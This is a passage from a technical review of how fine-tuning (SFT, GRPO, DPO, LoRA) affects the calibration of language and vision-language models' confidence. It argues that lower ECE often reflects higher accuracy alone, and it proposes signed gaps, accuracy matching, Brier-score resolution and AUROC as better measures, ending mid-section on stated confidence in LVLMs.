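GRPO also lowered ECE in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.9 points, which is more than enough to explain the fall, so the lower ECEs alone don't show that GRPO improved calibration.

For the 4B model on CommonsenseQA, for instance, GRPO raised accuracy from 76.97% to 81.84%. If confidence had stayed the same, ECE would have fallen from 20.96 to 16.09. It fell only to 16.98, so confidence moved slightly in the wrong direction. The same is true in ten of the other eleven comparisons. The differences between measured and expected ECE are mostly under two points, and sampling error could explain many of them individually, but they provide no evidence that GRPO made the models' confidence more realistic.

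Yaldiz and colleagues also attribute most of GRPO's gains in ECE to higher accuracy. After GRPO, the 1.7B model's accuracy and ECE add up to 100.00 on both moderation datasets, so it must have been almost completely certain of every answer. Its ECE improved on both datasets, but its AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.57 on OpenAI Moderation and from 0.69 to 0.56 on XSTest, which made its confidence nearly useless for finding errors. GRPO doesn't always have this effect, since the larger models' AUROC rose in three cases out of four.

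GRPO did not correct the overconfidence because its reward ignored the model's confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues gave a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, whatever the answer's probability. GRPO could still have favoured less confident answers by chance, but the models produced hardly any. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training question from the original models, at least 94% of the answers had an answer-token probability above 0.99. They also argue that GRPO would make a calibrated model overconfident, because if the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.7, each reward would push that probability higher.

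Xie and colleagues found similar results with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is also text-only. Besides SFT and GRPO, they tried DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model to favour a preferred answer over a rejected one. For tasks with a fixed list of answers, the preferred answer was the right label and the rejected one a random wrong label. On those four tasks, the original model was overconfident in all ten of its confidence groups, so the test's main assumption holds.

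| Task | ECE before | GRPO: predicted, measured | DPO: predicted, measured | SFT: predicted, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 14.9 | 11.6, 12.0 | 10.1, 10.5 | 10.0, 1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.6 | 17.6, 18.9 | 16.0, 17.2 | 14.3, 1.4 |
| AG News | 13.2 | 10.0, 10.8 | 9.3, 10.1 | 8.4, 2.2 |
| HellaSwag | 18.2 | 12.4, 13.7 | 8.5, 10.0 | 6.5, 4.0 |

ECE fell on every task with GRPO and DPO, but by less than the gain in accuracy alone would predict. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO's higher accuracy "mechanically reduced" the gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the underlying problem, and they explain DPO's lower ECE the same way. Averaged over all seven tasks, AUROC barely changed with GRPO (0.806 to 0.809) and fell to 0.785 with DPO.

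These results make the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning clearer than the raw ECEs do. On HellaSwag, for example, DPO cut ECE from 18.2 to 10.0 points, but none of that drop came from better confidence values.

### Evidence from vision-language models

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between models. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) tested eight LVLMs, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, on a matching task. Each model had to pick out a picture from 12 to 18 similar ones, such as photographs of baskets or dogs, and state its confidence from 0 to 100. In some conditions the model received a full description of the picture, while in others it received only a vague one or had to identify the picture by asking questions.

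Accuracy ranged from 13.5% to 89.9% across models and conditions. The rank correlation between ECE and accuracy was −0.96, so the ordering by ECE was almost exactly the reverse of the ordering by accuracy. Wang and Rambow point out that less accurate models tend to have larger gaps between confidence and accuracy even when their patterns of confidence are similar, and they relied on calibration plots instead of ECE.

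The models' stated confidence generally fell when they had less information, but it stayed too high to match their accuracy. The stronger models' confidence may also have been a better guide to whether their answers were correct. ECE can't show whether it was, because the ranking would have been much the same either way.

In text-only models, Yang and colleagues found a weaker correlation, −0.67, between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE. They compared larger models with smaller ones and reasoning modes with non-reasoning modes on five datasets.

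*VL-Calibration* reports figures for an LVLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, before and after reinforcement learning that explicitly rewards good calibration of the model's stated confidence. The figures therefore do not test ordinary fine-tuning. One of the two training methods, RLCR, includes a Brier score for the stated confidence in the reward. The paper's own method also trains the model to state a separate confidence in what it sees.

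| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy | ECE predicted from accuracy | ECE measured | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.516 | – | 0.421 | 0.763 |
| RLCR | 0.704 | 0.233 | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| *VL-Calibration*'s method | 0.727 | 0.210 | 0.098 | 0.763 |

Both RLCR and the paper's own method train directly for calibration. But if the original model was overconfident throughout, higher accuracy explains about three-quarters of the fall in ECE with RLCR and about two-thirds with the paper's method. AUROC fell with RLCR and ended up unchanged with the paper's method.

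*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is very high, even a model that is certain of every answer has a low ECE. For example, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) tested small LVLMs on clear and degraded images, and one model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 for its internal confidence. But the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.95 for the internal confidence on the same answers.

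### Where the test fails

The test assumes that the original model is overconfident in every bin. If some bins are underconfident, accuracy plus ECE overstates the mean confidence, sometimes by a lot.

Xie and colleagues' results on TriviaQA without supporting documents are a real example, because the original model was underconfident on some answers and overconfident on others. The test would give 79.7% as the model's mean confidence, but averaging the confidences of its ten groups gives 72.1%.

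After GRPO, the error is much larger:

| TriviaQA without documents | Original | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 54.2 | 54.4 |
| ECE, points | 25.5 | 19.1 |
| Accuracy plus ECE | 79.7 | 73.5 |
| Actual mean confidence, % | 72.1 | 49.7 |

Mean confidence fell by 22 points, much more than the roughly six that the test suggests. The model went from 18 points overconfident on average to about five points underconfident. GRPO moved many answers from near-certainty to near-zero confidence, and about a quarter of the answers in the five lowest groups were right. Accuracy hardly changed, so it can't explain the lower ECE here. GRPO changed mean confidence more on this task than on any of the others, and AUROC improved from 0.829 to 0.869.

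A model whose accuracy and ECE add up to more than 100% can't be overconfident in every bin. Pandey and colleagues' doubtful starting figures for Gemma 3 4B on ScienceQA add up to about 111%.

Errors can also cancel within a bin, where neither ECE nor the test would detect them. *Chinese Decision* reports a pooled ECE of 0.28 points for one model, although its ECE in each subject area was between 1.1 and 4.0 points. The model was overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones. Pooling the answers put both kinds of error in the same bins, where they offset each other.

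A subtler objection is that mean confidence would not stay fixed even if fine-tuning left the model's confidence habits alone. Most models are more confident when they are right, so turning a wrong answer into a right one should raise its confidence somewhat. Yang and colleagues therefore hold confidence fixed separately for right and wrong answers. If the mean is $\mu_1$ for right answers and $\mu_0$ for wrong ones, and every bin is overconfident, then

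$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

Each additional point of accuracy now lowers ECE by $1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0$ points, which is less than one if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. For example, if mean confidence is 0.95 on correct answers and 0.80 on wrong ones, each point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.85 points.

This makes little difference for Yaldiz and colleagues' models, which were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. On CommonsenseQA, the original 1.7B model's mean confidence on wrong answers must have been at least 0.92, even if its confidence on right answers was 1. Accuracy then accounts for between 0.98 and 1.06 of the 22.55 points. The GRPO results also hold, because measured ECE is still above the prediction in the same eleven comparisons. The choice would matter more for a model whose confidence already separated right answers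 from wrong ones well.

### Signed gaps

When individual confidence values are available, the simplest control is to report mean confidence minus accuracy, rather than inferring the mean from ECE. The difference is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. ECE discards this sign, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes, so a single value can include both. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, proposed a signed measure called Net Calibration Error. They found that the models they tested, including the LVLMs GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, usually stated confidence that was too high.

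Signed gaps show when a model has swung from overconfidence to underconfidence, a change that can look like a small improvement in ECE. On HellaSwag, fine-tuning lowered the mean confidence of Xie and colleagues' SFT model by 10.5 points, from 97.8% to 87.3%, and left it underconfident, with a signed gap of −4.0 points. Comparing only its ECE of 4.0 points with the predicted 6.5 would suggest that confidence had changed by just 2.5 points.

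A signed average can be zero when large errors cancel, so papers should report it alongside ECE. Reporting the signed gap for each bin and question type would show both the TriviaQA pattern and the one in *Chinese Decision*.

It also helps to report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) defines overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong answers, $o$, and underconfidence as the mean doubt (one minus confidence) on right answers, $u$. Neither depends directly on how many answers are right. For a calibrated model, they must satisfy

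$$\frac{a}{1 - a} = \frac{o}{u}$$

A model with a mean confidence of 0.9 on right answers and 0.6 on wrong ones has $u = 0.1$ and $o = 0.6$. Its overall mean confidence equals its accuracy when accuracy is about 86%. At 70% accuracy, its mean confidence is 0.81, so it is overconfident by 11 points. At 90%, its mean confidence is 0.87, so it is underconfident by three points. The same confidence on right and wrong answers can therefore be too high, about right or too low overall, depending on accuracy. A model that becomes much more accurate has to become more confident to stay calibrated, or it can end up underconfident.

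### Versions matched on accuracy

If two versions of a model have nearly the same accuracy, a difference in their ECE can't come from one getting more answers right. A team can find such pairs by saving checkpoints throughout training and choosing ones with similar accuracy.

The early and late Llama3-8B checkpoints in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* differ in accuracy by only 0.4 points. If confidence had stayed the same, that difference could have changed ECE by at most 0.4 points, so nearly all of the 3.5-point rise in ECE must have come from changes in confidence.

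Yaldiz and colleagues report an even closer match in accuracy. Their version of GRPO keeps the ordinary reward for the reasoning but trains the answer token separately, pushing the model towards giving all the options equal probability when its answer is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, the 1.7B model reached 73.73% accuracy with this method and 73.67% with ordinary GRPO, but its ECE was 15.97 with the new method and 24.39 with the ordinary one. The number of right answers can't explain this 8.4-point difference in ECE.

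Matching works best for comparing two training methods, or early and late stages of one run. It is less useful for comparing a fine-tuned model with the original, because if accuracy rose by 30 points, no late checkpoint will match the original's accuracy. Yang and colleagues reweight the answers instead. To compare a model that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time, they give each of the stronger model's right answers a weight of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and each of its wrong answers a weight of 0.4/0.2, or 2. This lowers the stronger model's weighted accuracy to 60% without discarding any answers.

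Reweighting can reverse which of two models looks better calibrated. On TriviaQA, the text-only Qwen2.5-72B was right 71.7% of the time and had an ECE of 20.6 points for its stated confidence. The 7B version was right 41.4% of the time and had an ECE of 32.8 points, so the larger model looks better calibrated. But when the larger model's results are reweighted to 41.4% accuracy, its ECE is 40.0 points, higher than the 7B version's. Across 720 comparisons using reweighting and two other controls, Yang and colleagues found 265 such reversals, 122 of which persisted in at least 95% of random resamplings of the questions. Reversals were much less common when the original accuracies were within ten points of each other.

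These reversals don't show that the larger models were badly calibrated in use. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Reweighted to 70% accuracy, it would have an ECE of 0.20, worse than the 0.05 of a weaker model that is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.75. The reweighted ECE describes what would happen if the stronger model made more errors without becoming less confident. It helps test whether an advantage came from accuracy, but a hospital choosing between the two models should look at their ordinary calibration on its own cases.

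### Questions whose correctness did not change

Another control keeps only the questions that the model got right both before and after fine-tuning, or wrong both times. The two versions therefore have the same accuracy on these questions and are right about the same ones. Yang and colleagues used this control to compare pairs of models and kept between 55% and 93% of the questions, with a median of 78%.

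This control leaves a biased sample of questions. Fine-tuning is most likely to change the answers to borderline questions, where moderate confidence is appropriate. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 20 difficult questions with a confidence of 0.5 and gets ten right, which is perfect calibration. If the original model got all 20 wrong, the control discards the ten that the fine-tuned model got right. The fine-tuned model got the other ten wrong, so it appears overconfident by 50 percentage points.

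ECE on the remaining questions is therefore hard to interpret, but it is still useful to compare how confidence changed on the questions the model got right both before and after fine-tuning and on those it got wrong both times. If fine-tuning lowers mean confidence more on the wrong answers than on the right ones, confidence separates the two groups better than it did before. A change in accuracy can't cause this, because no answer in either group changed between right and wrong. If confidence rises equally in both groups, fine-tuning has only made the model more certain.

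### Temperature scaling of both versions

A team can also apply temperature scaling to the original and the fine-tuned model, each with its own temperature, and compare the remaining calibration error. This removes most of the average gap between confidence and accuracy from both models, so any narrowing of that gap due to higher accuracy has little effect on the comparison. It also removes differences that could be corrected after training by fitting a single number. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that researchers should compare the log-likelihoods of image classifiers only at each model's best temperature. It also warns that log-likelihood still depends heavily on accuracy after this correction, so temperature scaling does not replace matching.

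Correcting the models' confidence before comparing them can change which one has the lower calibration error. Yaldiz and colleagues tried a related correction, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. They fitted it on OpenAI Moderation and also tested it on XSTest. Before the correction, the 8B model's ECE on XSTest was 13.54 with ordinary GRPO and 6.41 with their modified version. After it, ordinary GRPO had the lower ECE, at 1.62 compared with 3.52. The modified version kept its advantage for the two smaller models.

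The temperature has to suit the data used for the comparison. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) fitted a temperature of 0.50 on clear images, which doubles the model's scores and makes it more confident. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clear images and improved in most other conditions, but it rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. This is probably because the model was slightly underconfident on clear images but already far too confident in severe low light, where the same correction raised its confidence further.

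Temperature scaling can also affect AUROC when there are more than two possible answers, because it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) tested image classifiers and found that those whose AUROC improved with temperature scaling did not necessarily improve in ECE, and vice versa. A team using this control should therefore report both measures before and after scaling, and fit the temperatures on labelled examples that neither version saw in training.

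## What a narrower spread of confidence does and does not show

After the effect of accuracy is removed, the remaining change is in the confidence values themselves, and it is often most visible in their spread. Fine-tuning can turn a histogram that covers much of the range from 0 to 1 into one tall peak. The histogram includes many different questions, some harder than others, so a useful confidence should vary from one question to the next. The peak is therefore not a sign of reliability in the way that agreement between repeated measurements of the same thing is.

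### Three ways for confidence to narrow

The table shows 20 hypothetical answers, 14 right (●) and six wrong (○), as sideways histograms. The "Before" column shows the model before fine-tuning, and the other columns show three ways its spread of confidence could narrow. Accuracy is 70% in every column.

| Confidence | Before | Crowded near 1 | Crowded at the accuracy | Groups apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
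| 0.98 | | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●○○○○○○ | | |
| 0.90 | ●●●● | | | ●●●●●●● |
| 0.80 | ●●●○ | | | ●●●●●● |
| 0.70 | ●●●○ | | ●●●●●●●●●●●●●●○○○○○○ | |
| 0.60 | ●●○○ | | | |
| 0.50 | ●●○○ | | | ●○○○○ |
| 0.40 | | | | ○○ |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| **ECE** | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.21 |
| **AUROC** | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| **Brier score** | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

If confidence clusters near 1, the model is badly overconfident and its scores don't help users spot errors. Wang and colleagues' text model came close to this after training on questions it could already answer. If confidence clusters at the average accuracy, ECE drops to zero, but users still can't tell which answers to check.

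Confidence becomes more useful only in the case shown in the "Groups apart" column. There, confidence varies less among the right answers and less among the wrong ones, and the gap in confidence between the two groups is wider. A user can find all six errors by checking the seven least confident answers, compared with 16 before fine-tuning.

ECE is a poor measure here because it rises from 0.06 to 0.21 in the useful case, where the model has become underconfident about its best answers and overconfident about its worst. Isotonic regression could correct most of this, because the answers are already in nearly the right order. It could not separate right answers from wrong ones in the two crowded cases, because it gives equal confidences the same new value.

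The useful kind of narrowing can also be invisible in an ordinary histogram. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1^2$ be the mean and variance of confidence on right answers, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ the same for wrong answers, and $a$ the accuracy. The variance over all answers is

$$\text{Var}(c) = a\,\sigma_1^2 + (1-a)\,\sigma_0^2 + a(1-a)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$$

In the sketch, the variance within the two groups falls from 0.017 to 0.008, but the variance between them rises from 0.003 to 0.028. A plot that pools right and wrong answers would therefore show a wider spread than before.

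### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score separates these cases because it contains a term for each thing that matters. Take $n$ answers and group them by confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers with confidence $c_k$, of which a share $a_k$ are right. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}$$

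Calibration error is similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy, and it is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. Outcome uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The equation is exact if all the answers in a group have the same confidence, and approximate if the groups are bins that cover a range.

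Suppose Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70% right. Model B gives 60% of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the rest 0.4, and is right at those rates. Its accuracy is also 70%, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. Its resolution is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.06.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
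| Resolution | 0 | 0.06 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Model B's AUROC can be worked out from 100 of its answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. Of the right answers, 54 have a confidence of 0.9 and 16 have 0.4. Of the wrong answers, 6 have 0.9 and 24 have 0.4. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, and the two tie in 708. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 1,650 out of 2,100, or 0.79.

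Model B is more useful although its confidence is more spread out, and this does not depend on the particular numbers. In a perfectly calibrated model, $a_k$ equals $c_k$ in every group, so resolution is the variance of the confidence values. Between two such models with the same accuracy, the one with the narrower spread therefore always has the worse Brier score. For these models, it is a mistake to read a narrow peak as a sign of reliability.

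But a narrower spread doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost information. Suppose fine-tuning moved each of Model B's confidences halfway towards 0.7, to 0.80 and 0.55, without changing any answers. The same answers would still share a confidence value, so resolution would stay at 0.06 and AUROC at 0.79. The calibration error would grow from 0 to 0.015, but recalibration could remove it. A histogram of the pooled answers can't distinguish this kind of narrowing from a real loss of resolution.

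### Crowding near 1 in real models

Yaldiz and colleagues plotted the confidence values of their text-only 1.7B model next to its reliability diagrams. The values stayed crowded near 1 after GRPO, whereas SFT gave lower values with a broader spread, which in this case was an improvement. They recommend reading the histogram, the reliability diagram and ECE together, and they would regard a model with tightly clustered confidences as uncalibrated for practical purposes.

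This is a sound warning, but confidence scores clustered near 1 can still contain some information. The original models' AUROCs on OpenAI Moderation were well above 0.5, so even the difference between 0.98 and 0.999 was informative, though a ten-bin histogram hides it. Moving scores away from 1 also doesn't guarantee a better ranking, since the 1.7B model's AUROC on XSTest fell slightly after SFT.

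*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* gives an extreme example from an LVLM that the study did not fine-tune. It tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to four bits per weight and calculated confidence from the average log probability of the answer's tokens. On 2,000 questions about everyday photographs, every confidence score fell in the top bin, with a mean of 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would have accepted nearly all the wrong answers.

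On 2,000 photo captions, the model's confidences again all fell in the top bin. ECE was 0.087, compared with 0.443 on the questions, because 91.1% of the captions counted as right. As in the fixed-confidence test, the difference comes from accuracy alone. The scoring was lenient, since a caption passed if it shared a single content word with the reference. The much smaller SmolVLM2-500M was underconfident on the captions, with most of its confidences between 0.37 and 0.63 although 92.2% of its captions passed.

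For LoRA, *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) shows how crowding can develop during training. Its text-only models began to overfit after a couple of passes over multiple-choice questions. Their loss on held-out questions rose while accuracy hardly fell, they became more confident in their wrong answers, and ECE increased. The study also trained five LoRA versions of the same model and combined them. Each version was very confident, but they often gave different answers, and the combination overfitted much less on CommonsenseQA. The disagreement between versions contained information about uncertainty that each version's own confidence had largely lost.

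### Extreme values without extra calibration error

Confidence near 1 is not always overconfidence. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on text-only and vision-only models, not LVLMs, each with an added classification layer. Its plots cover Llama-2 7B, which labelled short texts as hate speech or not, and Swin-v2-Large, which classified faces by gender. Predicted probabilities clustered more between 0 and 0.1 and between 0.9 and 1 with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

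Both tasks have two labels, so the confidence in the chosen label can't be below 0.5. The plots must therefore show the probability of one particular label, and a value of 0.03 means a confidence of 0.97 in the other label. Both clusters thus consist of predictions made with confidence near 1.

Ding and colleagues interpret LoRA's clustering as a degree of overconfidence, but they also found that LoRA could match the accuracy of full fine-tuning and that ECE was fairly low and similar for the two methods. If two models are equally accurate and both well calibrated, the one with more extreme probabilities has the higher resolution. On these figures, the clustering could just as well be a small advantage. Separating the Brier score into its calibration and resolution terms would show which it was.

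### How a wider spread gives control over a threshold

Xie and colleagues tested how the spread of confidence affects a working system. The text-only Qwen3-4B-Instruct first answered TriviaQA questions without retrieval. If its confidence fell below a threshold, the system retrieved documents, had the model answer again, and kept the answer with the higher confidence. They tested both the untuned model and their SFT version.

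| Threshold | Untuned: questions looked up | Untuned: accuracy gain, points | SFT: questions looked up | SFT: accuracy gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.09 | 1.6% | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 10.24 | 57.6% | 18.75 |
| 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.62 | 83.5% | 19.66 |
| Always look up | 100% | 17.77 | 100% | 19.75 |

The untuned model looked up between 25% and 31% of the questions at any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so changing the threshold had little effect. Over the same range, the share the tuned model looked up rose from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a threshold of 0.7, it looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the gain available from always looking up.

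By subtraction, only 5.6% of the untuned model's confidences lay between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with about 82% of the tuned model's. The rest of the untuned model's confidences were at the ends of the scale, with a quarter near 0 and more than two-thirds near 1. Because the ends are so far apart, the untuned model probably had the larger standard deviation. Standard deviation is therefore a bad measure of how finely a model grades its confidence.

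Xie and colleagues also argue that the tuned model was better at choosing which questions to look up. At a threshold of 0.2, it looked up 19.4% of them and gained 8.31 points of accuracy, or 0.43 points for each 1% of questions looked up, compared with 0.36 for the untuned model at a threshold of 0.1. But the tuned model was slightly less accurate without documents, and both models reached about 72% when they looked up every question, so the tuned model had more to gain per lookup. The untuned model's final accuracy was slightly higher at these thresholds, at about 62% after looking up 21.5% of the questions, compared with about 61% for the tuned model. The rise in AUROC on the same task is better evidence that the tuned model's confidence had become more informative.

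A team could also have recovered some of the lost control without fine-tuning. The untuned model's AUROC was already high, and many of its confidences lay between 0.9 and 1, so a threshold such as 0.98 or 0.999 would have sent more questions to be looked up. The team would need labelled examples to find such a threshold, whereas a round number like 0.7 already works with the tuned model. The SFT data also included examples of judging answers right or wrong, so ordinary SFT may produce fewer confidences in the middle of the scale.

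### When fine-tuning spreads probability out

In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) report a case in which fine-tuning made a model less certain but not much more accurate. They fine-tuned seven text-only models with LoRA on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects, then tested them on 100 questions in each of six other languages. Every question had four options.

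They used entropy to measure how evenly each model divided its probability among a question's options. Entropy is 0 bits if one option has all the probability and 2 bits if all four have the same. Higher entropy usually means lower confidence in the chosen answer, but it doesn't measure how much confidence varies across questions.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct's entropy rose by 0.42 bits on average, while its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning interfered with a model that was already well calibrated. By "well calibrated", however, they mean that it put most of its probability on one option. They did not compare confidence with accuracy, and their own figures by language suggest a different reading:

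| Language | Accuracy, % | Change in entropy, bits | Change in the top option's lead | Change in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 37 → 42 | +1.05 | −0.43 | +0.01 |
| Maltese | 54 → 61 | +0.80 | −0.34 | +0.02 |
| Hebrew | 81 → 81 | +0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Japanese | 84 → 82 | +0.21 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Korean | 90 → 89 | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| French | 91 → 90 | +0.11 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

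The model became much less confident in the two languages it read worst and only slightly less confident in those it read well, as we would expect if its calibration were improving. In Amharic, the top option's average lead over the runner-up fell by 0.43, so it must have been at least 0.43 before fine-tuning. With four options, that requires an average confidence of at least 0.57. The model answered only 37% of those questions correctly, so it had been overconfident by at least 20 points.

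A version of the Brier score that covers all four options supports this. For one question it equals

$$1 - 2p_{\text{right}} + \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$ and $p_{\text{right}}$ that of the right answer. Dividing the probability more evenly makes the last term smaller. In Amharic and Maltese the right answer's probability also rose slightly, so the score almost certainly improved. In the other four languages the changes are too small to tell, and 100 questions per language would not settle the matter anyway.

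GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger text model, changed in the opposite direction for an equally good reason. It became more certain mostly because it had moved probability onto right answers. Its average entropy fell by 0.34 bits, the probability it gave to the right answer rose by 0.29, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 79%.

### Right and wrong answers moving apart

Evidence that training separates the confidence of right and wrong answers is harder to find. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) has an example from text-only models, but it compares two training methods, not one model before and after training. One method was a standard combination of SFT on worked reasoning and reinforcement learning, and the other was the paper's own, CoMT+CCRL. The paper computed confidence from the most uncertain number in the model's working and counted how many right and wrong answers scored above 0.5.

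| Model | Training | Wrong answers above 0.5 | Right answers above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | Standard | 24.43% | 20.12% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | CoMT+CCRL | 15.34% | 32.11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 12.33% | 13.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoMT+CCRL | 10.37% | 16.72% |

After standard training, LLaMA's wrong answers were slightly more likely than its right ones to have a confidence above 0.5, so such a score didn't indicate correctness. With CoMT+CCRL, confidence above 0.5 was twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones. The difference in confidence between Qwen's right and wrong answers also grew, but by much less. The paper describes the result as well-calibrated confidence, but these counts measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and don't test whether answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

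Few papers plot an LVLM's confidence before and after fine-tuning. Sayem, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) do so in *HandVQA* for LLaVA-Mistral-7B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA on more than a million multiple-choice questions about the positions of finger joints in photographs. They asked the model to state how likely each answer was, then plotted separate histograms for right and wrong answers.

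Before fine-tuning, the model gave many wrong answers with high confidence. Afterwards it gave fewer of these, and its confidence shifted towards low and middle values. Sayem and colleagues conclude that calibration improved but that the model became underconfident. They infer the underconfidence from a reliability diagram in which most points lie below the diagonal. In a standard reliability diagram such points indicate overconfidence, so it is unclear whether the remaining error is underconfidence or overconfidence.

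The drop in confident errors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning removed most errors of some kinds. On questions about the distance between joints in one of the test sets, accuracy rose from 13% to 87%, so the number of confident wrong answers would have fallen steeply even if the model had stayed just as confident when wrong. To show that confidence in right and wrong answers moved apart, the histograms would need to give the percentage of each group at each confidence level rather than counts. Many right answers also reportedly received cautious confidences, which suggests that confidence may have fallen for both groups.

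### What to report

A paper that claims fine-tuning made confidence more reliable should plot confidence separately for right and wrong answers, before and after training. It should scale each histogram to its own group and state the number of answers. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) splits its histograms by correctness for GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude, without fine-tuning them. The histograms show that most stated confidences were high and that the share of right answers at each level did not match the stated value. If most values exceed 0.9, the plot also needs finer bins near 1, because one tall bar would hide any difference between the groups.

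Papers should report AUROC alongside the histograms because it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and does not depend on bins. It would reveal losses like those in *Confident in a Confidence Score*, where fine-tuning made confidence scores worse at identifying right answers in 35 of 72 combinations of text model and score. Directions seem to be mixed up in the study's main totals, and the same error may affect this count, so authors also need to state whether a higher score means more or less confidence.

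Resolution supplies the missing information, provided that papers report it with the other two terms of the Brier score, since higher accuracy alone can improve the total. Both versions of a model should use the same number of bins. Results from small test sets call for caution because chance differences in accuracy between bins raise the measured resolution. With 200 answers, ten equal bins and 70% accuracy, confidence unrelated to correctness would still produce a resolution of about 0.01.

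## Which kind of confidence fine-tuning changes

Studies of fine-tuning can reach opposite conclusions because some calculate confidence from token probabilities and others ask the model for a number. Ordinary SFT trains the token probabilities but gives the model no examples of stating how sure it is. A lower ECE for answer probabilities is therefore no evidence that the confidence percentage a chatbot gives its users has become more reliable.

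### What training on answers leaves out

When SFT trains a model to answer B to a question about a chest X-ray, the loss acts directly on the probability of B. A stated confidence of 90 depends instead on the probability of writing "90" after the image, the question, the answer B and a request for a confidence. No training example contains such a request or reply, so the loss doesn't depend on what number the model would give.

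Fine-tuning can still change stated confidence, but only as a side effect of updating the weights that produce it. For instance, after Sayem and colleagues fine-tuned an LVLM on questions about hands, its stated confidence shifted lower. The loss does not ensure that such a shift brings confidence closer to accuracy.

The effect of SFT on sample agreement depends on how the model answers. If it outputs only a letter, agreement follows the letter's probability, so SFT trains both. If it reasons first, agreement depends on how often separate lines of reasoning reach the same answer, and SFT on answer letters alone does not train the reasoning.

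Training that rewards only correct answers can do little to improve the calibration of stated confidence. In a text-only experiment reported in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics, using reinforcement learning. On eight mathematical test sets, average accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.2%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 34.4 to 31.5 points. On eight general test sets, accuracy fell slightly and ECE rose from 46.9 to 51.5 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence rose by two to three points in both groups, so the small calibration gain in mathematics came entirely from higher accuracy.

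### Stated confidence in LVLMs

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured stated confidence in ten LVLMs, asking each to reason before answering. The table gives results for six of them on MMMU-Pro (university-level questions) and MathVision (mathematics with diagrams). The implied confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest the mean confidence could be.

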